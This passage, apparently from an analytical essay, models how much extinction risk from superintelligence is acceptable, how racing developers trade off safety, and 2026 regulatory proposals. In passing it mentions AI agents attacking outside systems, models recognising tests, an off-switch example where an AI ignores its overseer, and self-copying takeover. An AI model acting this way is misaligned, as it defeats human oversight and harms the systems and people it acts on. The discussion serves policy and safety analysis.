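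American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year over 20 years. Jones concludes that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since, but reaching $300 billion would require a several-thousandfold increase from the 2020 level.

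The spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk substantially. If spending $100,000 per person lowered the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the benefit would be worth $10,000 per person, and the programme would waste most of its budget. Nobody knows how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, and there may be too few trained researchers to spend $300 billion well. Given these uncertainties, it makes more sense to increase spending in steps and measure the results than to keep it near zero.

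Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people who already had a safe, fast-growing AI economy would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in the example grows by 30 per cent a year and would return to its original level after about eight years. But the figure can't serve as a budget for today's economy, which doesn't grow that fast.

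### Surgery for eight billion people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting much higher risks. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing and other diseases. Without it, everyone now alive will die, and about 170,000 people do so every day. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for someone whose heart disease will soon be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

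In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases their expected remaining life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

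This result depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing. The model also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40 years, but Bostrom points out that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. In later versions he gives extra years less weight, and these versions usually favour longer delays.

In *full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves those of future generations for later work. His more detailed results also don't always favour an immediate launch.

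### When waiting pays

Delaying superintelligence makes sense only if safety improves enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime, much as a patient may postpone an operation if a better surgeon will be available next year. Bostrom uses an average of 40 remaining years of life, which corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year.

Suppose the risk of a disastrous launch is 20 per cent. Launching now gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If people wait a year and the risk falls to 10 per cent, they can expect 0.975 × 0.9 × 1,400 years plus the year they waited, or about 1,229. If the risk doesn't fall, they can expect only about 1,093. The table repeats the calculation and adds the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives when later years count as much as earlier ones.

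| Initial risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch after a year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 1,120 | 1,093 | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 1,120 | 1,120 | 8 months |
| 20% | Half | 1,120 | 1,229 | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 700 | 683 | None |
| 50% | A tenth | 700 | 752 | 9.4 years |
| 50% | Half | 700 | 1,025 | 3.9 years |

In this model, a pause that produces no safety research leads to more deaths and brings no benefit. Faster safety progress can shorten the best delay, as in the last two rows, because the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. If each later year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, living for centuries is worth much less, and people should never launch if the risk is 50 per cent and never falls.

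Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die in a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate of 2.5 per cent is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining life expectancy, although most people now alive will die decades from now. At 0.75 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 per cent risk to about 19.5 per cent, while at 2.5 per cent the risk has to fall to 18 per cent. For delays of several decades, the higher rate becomes more realistic as today's population ages.

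Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore often favours developing AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, allowing repeated safety tests during the pause lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent.

But this plan requires developers to hold a dangerous system safely while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing tests, so a system can do harm before launch. Models often recognise when they are being tested, so a developer may learn less from a good result than Bostrom's scenario assumes. Bostrom warns that tests have value only if decision-makers respond to them, and that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

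### Learning from a small start

Developers and governments can also learn by using AI in a few places first. In 2023, Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how society learns over time how harmful a new technology is. As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and harms if the harms are partly irreversible.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and that it is worth 100 if safe and does permanent damage of 300 if harmful. If every industry adopts it at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If a tenth of the economy tries it for a year first, any damage falls to 30, and the delay lowers the technology's value to 95 if it proves safe. The expected value is then 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 30 = 70.

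If people could undo most of the damage, a trial would matter less. Suppose the loss from a harmful technology were only 10. Adopting it everywhere would be worth 78 and the trial about 76, so it would be slightly better to skip the trial. A firm can therefore reasonably adopt a writing assistant in every department on the same day and still limit an agent that signs contracts to a trial in one office.

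A trial limits damage only if the damage stays where the trial takes place. One hospital can test an AI surgery scheduler without endangering other hospitals. But if an AI could copy itself and take over other systems, using it in a tenth of the economy might carry almost as much risk as using it everywhere. A small trial may also fail to reveal dangers, such as collusion, that appear only when many firms use the same system.

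*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI and the option of pausing for safety work. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

### Who takes the risk, and who gains?

Unlike a patient consenting to an operation, most people will have no direct say in whether a company launches a dangerous AI. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide, and they may be unusually willing to take risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* suggests that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. The model therefore implies that better safety techniques won't always reduce the total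 risk, because such people may respond by launching sooner.

No policy can win everyone's consent. Some terminally ill people would object to a delay that might deprive them of a cure, and others would object to a launch. But a company that decides alone has no mandate from either group. A public decision would at least let people argue about the size of the risk and vote out officials who misjudge it.

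Income also affects how much risk people should accept. In the one-off example with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26 per cent risk for a tenfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6.5 per cent. Poor people have the most to gain, provided they receive a share. Suppose instead that half the population consumes 19 times as much as before and the other half's consumption stays the same. Average consumption still rises tenfold, but the half that gains nothing should accept no risk, and the acceptable risk for the population as a whole falls from 13 to about 7 per cent.

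Adding up everyone's expected benefits can also hide who dies. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. If we apply Bostrom's simplest formula to certain deaths, it leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. It would justify a launch that killed 96 per cent of people, because the other 4 per cent would gain enough years to raise the average from 40 to 56.

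Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose humanity could otherwise survive for 10,000 years and each year counts equally. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 100 years, so it would justify a delay of several decades. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that such reasoning could justify very long delays. Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more, unless AI also lengthens lives. In that case the acceptable risk rises instead, and can exceed 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. This assumes that people would never find another way to lengthen their lives.

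Governments don't have to settle how much future people count before they spend more on safety. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that concern for the far future can demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### The risk of the last step

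All these risk limits come from comparing a dangerous AI with no AI, but an operator can also choose a more restricted system. Suppose that an AI with strict restrictions on what it may do would triple consumption at a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction, and that removing the restrictions would increase consumption tenfold instead but raise the risk to 5 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, the unrestricted AI passes the earlier test, because its risk is well below the 13 per cent limit. But its expected value is 0.95 × 6.9, or about 6.56, while that of the restricted AI is 0.995 × 6.67, or about 6.63, so people should keep the restrictions.

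With logarithmic utility, removing the restrictions is the better choice on the same figures, by 7.9 to 7.1. The choice depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value, but in both cases having the restricted AI makes people more cautious about going further. Once they can triple their consumption at almost no risk, the rest of the tenfold gain justifies an additional risk of roughly 3 per cent with a risk aversion of 2, and about 14 per cent with logarithmic utility. If they started with no AI, the full tenfold gain would justify risks of 13 and 28 per cent respectively.

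## Can safeguards survive competition?

An operator that keeps its AI restricted may lose to a rival that removes its restrictions. If every operator expects this, each may remove its own restrictions first, even though all would be safer if nobody did.

### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8 and has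 a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

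Suppose *µ* is 2, *e* is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 0.1/2, or 5 percentage points. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway.

- With two teams, each wins half the time, so the cut costs 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At full safety, the extra chance of winning is also worth 0.05, so neither team gains by cutting.
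- With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the cut costs only 0.02, and the teams keep cutting. They stop at a safety level of 0.4, where the extra chance of winning is worth only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The risk of disaster is then 60 per cent.

In general, *n* teams settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or stronger enmity (*e*) lower the safety level. If enmity in the example falls to 0.5, five teams settle at a safety level of 0.8 and the risk drops to 20 per cent.

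Information changes the result because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose. With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 1.8 therefore chooses 0.9, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The team with 0.4 wins only if its rival is even weaker, but if it does win, its AI is very dangerous.

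When every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and enmity (*e*) is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just below 0.2, and would rather take that risk than lose. The leader therefore cuts its level to 0.3, where the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. The table gives the average risk of disaster in each case.

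| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, but extra teams don't always increase the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

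### What the model assumes

Much of the danger in the model comes from the assumptions that the race has one winner and that a rival's success can be almost as bad as a disaster. A company director who thinks a disaster could kill her family should mind it far more than losing to a competitor. With enmity of only 0.1 and *µ* = 2, five teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions. If they know one another's capabilities, however, the risk of disaster is still about 12 per cent, because the two leading teams are sometimes almost level. The teams in the model also know how dangerous their AI is, so a team that underestimates the danger will cut precautions more than the formula predicts.

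In the model, safety also brings no reward until somebody wins. Anthropic's chief executive disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

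To include such a reward in the model, suppose customers and staff give a fully safe team a benefit worth 0.1, whether or not it wins, and a partly safe team a proportional share. In the example with five uninformed teams and full enmity, safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A benefit of 0.3 would be enough for full safety. Nobody has measured the real benefit, and customers can reward only the precautions they can see. Zvi adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also pushes its competitors to develop AI faster.

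### Pauses and delays in 2026

Public tests rank the leading developers within days of a release, so these developers are nearest to the case in which everyone knows everything. They are also close in capability. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and full precautions would delay it by a year. In the model, at full enmity, it would take only a quarter of those precautions.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several leading developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". Any developer could make this promise and never have to stop,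 because the others might not agree.

But developers did slow down on their own later in the year, which the simplest version of the model doesn't predict. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It gives no figure for this cost, and complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The pause came after its agents had attacked outside systems, so the company may also have feared the consequences of another incident.

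Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January. Small-scale research continues. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

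Outsiders can't easily confirm that sacrifice. Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The post argues that the schedule did change, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

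The delay is also small compared with the speed of development. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with six weeks of no work would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. So competition allowed a delay, but not one long enough to return development to its earlier pace.

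### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then repeats this check. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

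In the race model, an agreement matters only if it changes what a team gains by cutting safety. The accord could do this if an auditor's bad report made a company lose customers. But it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly.

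The accord might still prepare the way for a law, because companies that already have auditors and board committees would find it easier to accept a legal duty to have them. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that the text leaves open making some provisions binding later. Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

### Three ways to set a limit

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier.

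1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
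4. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block those that failed.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules.

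The waiting period is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. It also limits the number of generations in a year to about four with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however quickly AI does the research. But if each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, a year with four generations would still make it about five times as fast, and a year with six about eleven times. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year and so limits little by itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

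At Russell's discount rate of 5 per cent, delaying general AI by three months reduces its value by about 1.2 per cent. One such delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting that value safely by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Repeating the delay for every generation of AI would lose more of the value, and each delay would have to reveal something new to be worthwhile.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit based on intelligence instead of time. Their "evolving limits" would cap how far AI may exceed people, and society could raise them as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The first test would be how well a model can be monitored, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's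 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so such a rule might have delayed it.

Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The off-switch game supports their argument, because the AI in the earlier example deferred to a person only if she was wrong less than 46 per cent of the time. Someone who can't understand the AI's proposals at all may be wrong about half the time, so the AI would serve her interests by ignoring her.

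The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, goes furthest. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

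| Proposal | What it limits | Who would enforce it | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Speed of AI-assisted development, and models that fail safety standards | Government, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Two to three months per generation, or more if a model fails |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | How far AI exceeds people in intelligence | Not specified | Gains from AI that people can't yet monitor or understand |
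| Sanders–Casar bill | All superintelligence, and advanced development during the pause | A new federal department and the courts | New advanced models for a time, and superintelligence for good |

How much each proposal would give up depends on where the gains come from. A ban would still allow proof-writing systems, coding agents and most other current uses of this year's models, provided its definition didn't cover them, but it would give up the cures that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring. Amodei's principles would preserve the chance of those cures, but also more of the danger.

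### Limits that nobody can measure

All three proposals need a way to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute, and OpenAI has published its own progress even though this information is commercially sensitive.

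Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it acts, so an agent with better tools or more time to think can do more harm with no change in perplexity. The figure also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on a common method to compare results.

The bill's definition is even harder to apply. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Depending on the tasks, a prosecutor might argue that this covers systems already on sale. A narrower definition would create the opposite problem, since developers might not learn that a model could disempower humanity until after they had built it.

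Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, think case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Official approval could then become "safety-washing" that lets companies continue dangerous work. This argument counts against Amodei's second and fifth principles, but much less against his waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. Someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait, and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

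### Too much regulation, or too little?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of such regulatory capture in 2025. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the proposed auditors would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders.

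Such ties are a good reason to let the government choose and pay the auditors, though they don't show that an audit would be wrong. When regulation protects large companies, it usually does so through fixed costs. A $50 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million. Amodei's rules would spare most small companies because they would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic would still have to pay.

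Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, worries that Anthropic will support rules that are too weak. He likes many of the proposals, but points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws. It would also let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei promises to make his principles a top priority. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the principles into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

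Others think slowing down is not enough. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. The calculation above supports him, since even the 90-day wait allows research to become about five times as fast in a year. Casar wants a ban because he thinks nobody should build an AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He says he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how he would discover this in time.

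A law faces political obstacles too. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that the incoming Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to act, but that Trump could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. American restraint may therefore depend mostly on the states and on agreements among the companies until at least 2029.

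### How rivals can check on each other

Companies can keep an agreement to slow down if they discover cheating early enough. Suppose two developers agree to move slowly for 12 months. One that secretly speeds up gains 4 units a month until the other finds out. Both then race for the remaining months, and the cheater earns 4 units a month less than if the agreement had held. Cheating therefore gains 8 and loses 40 if discovery takes two months, but gains 36 and loses 12 if it takes nine. The same reasoning explains how firms can keep prices high without a cartel, though here the cooperation would benefit the public. The agreement fails if a cheater can build a decisive lead before anyone notices, because its rival can then no longer respond.

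Embedded evaluators could shorten the time to discovery. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded his five principles, describes them as the key to verifying any agreement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that, by Amodei's own admission, Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but the company still chooses "what to include and omit". Evaluators with their own access could look for what the company left out.

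Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Zvi reports that the companies haven't let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. Six people also can't follow everything a large company does with its models, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Amodei's third principle would fix that last problem by making the evaluators' presence a legal requirement.

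In the race model, teams cut safety when they learn how capable their rivals are. Evaluators may also reduce this harm, because they could report that a company had kept its promises without revealing how good its next model was. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores instead gives rivals information about its capabilities. If developers can't agree on limits, the scores may only show each of them how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, and their model doesn't allow teams to make them.

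Competition law may also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

A duty to report incidents would let developers learn from one another's failures and show when a competitor's safeguards had broken down. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. The companies that search hardest will report the most incidents, so a regulator that simply punished high numbers would encourage them to search less.

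Inspectors can check chips more easily than they can check developers' promises. If an international agreement limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, Aguirre's starting figure, a run at the limit would occupy about 127,000 chips for three months, assuming each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre that large is hard to hide. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant records of their work for inspectors. If a developer secretly used a tenth of its registered chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been used for it.

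However, the inspector would learn nothing about unregistered chips. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. At the rate Aguirre cites, the same model would need only about 1,300 chips after five years. And in reinforcement learning, much of the work is running a model on practice tasks, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart without copying the developer's secrets, which still needs a lot of research.

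### China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and many officials and executives fear that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order on AI for this reason, telling reporters he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The order he later signed relies on voluntary cooperation.

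Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

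In the race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so export controls can raise safety by increasing the lead or lower it by increasing enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5. If controls increase the lead to 0.4 and leave enmity unchanged, safety rises to 0.67. If they also raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4. A government that restricts chips therefore has a strong reason to reassure its rival in other ways.

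The United States and China have made a small start. In September, the White House announced a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each side recognise an attack by a runaway agent as an accident. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for such an agreement. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch their destruction. A copied set of model weights fits on a few storage drives, so inspectors would probably have to count chips instead. Each government would then have to let them into data centres that its military may also use.
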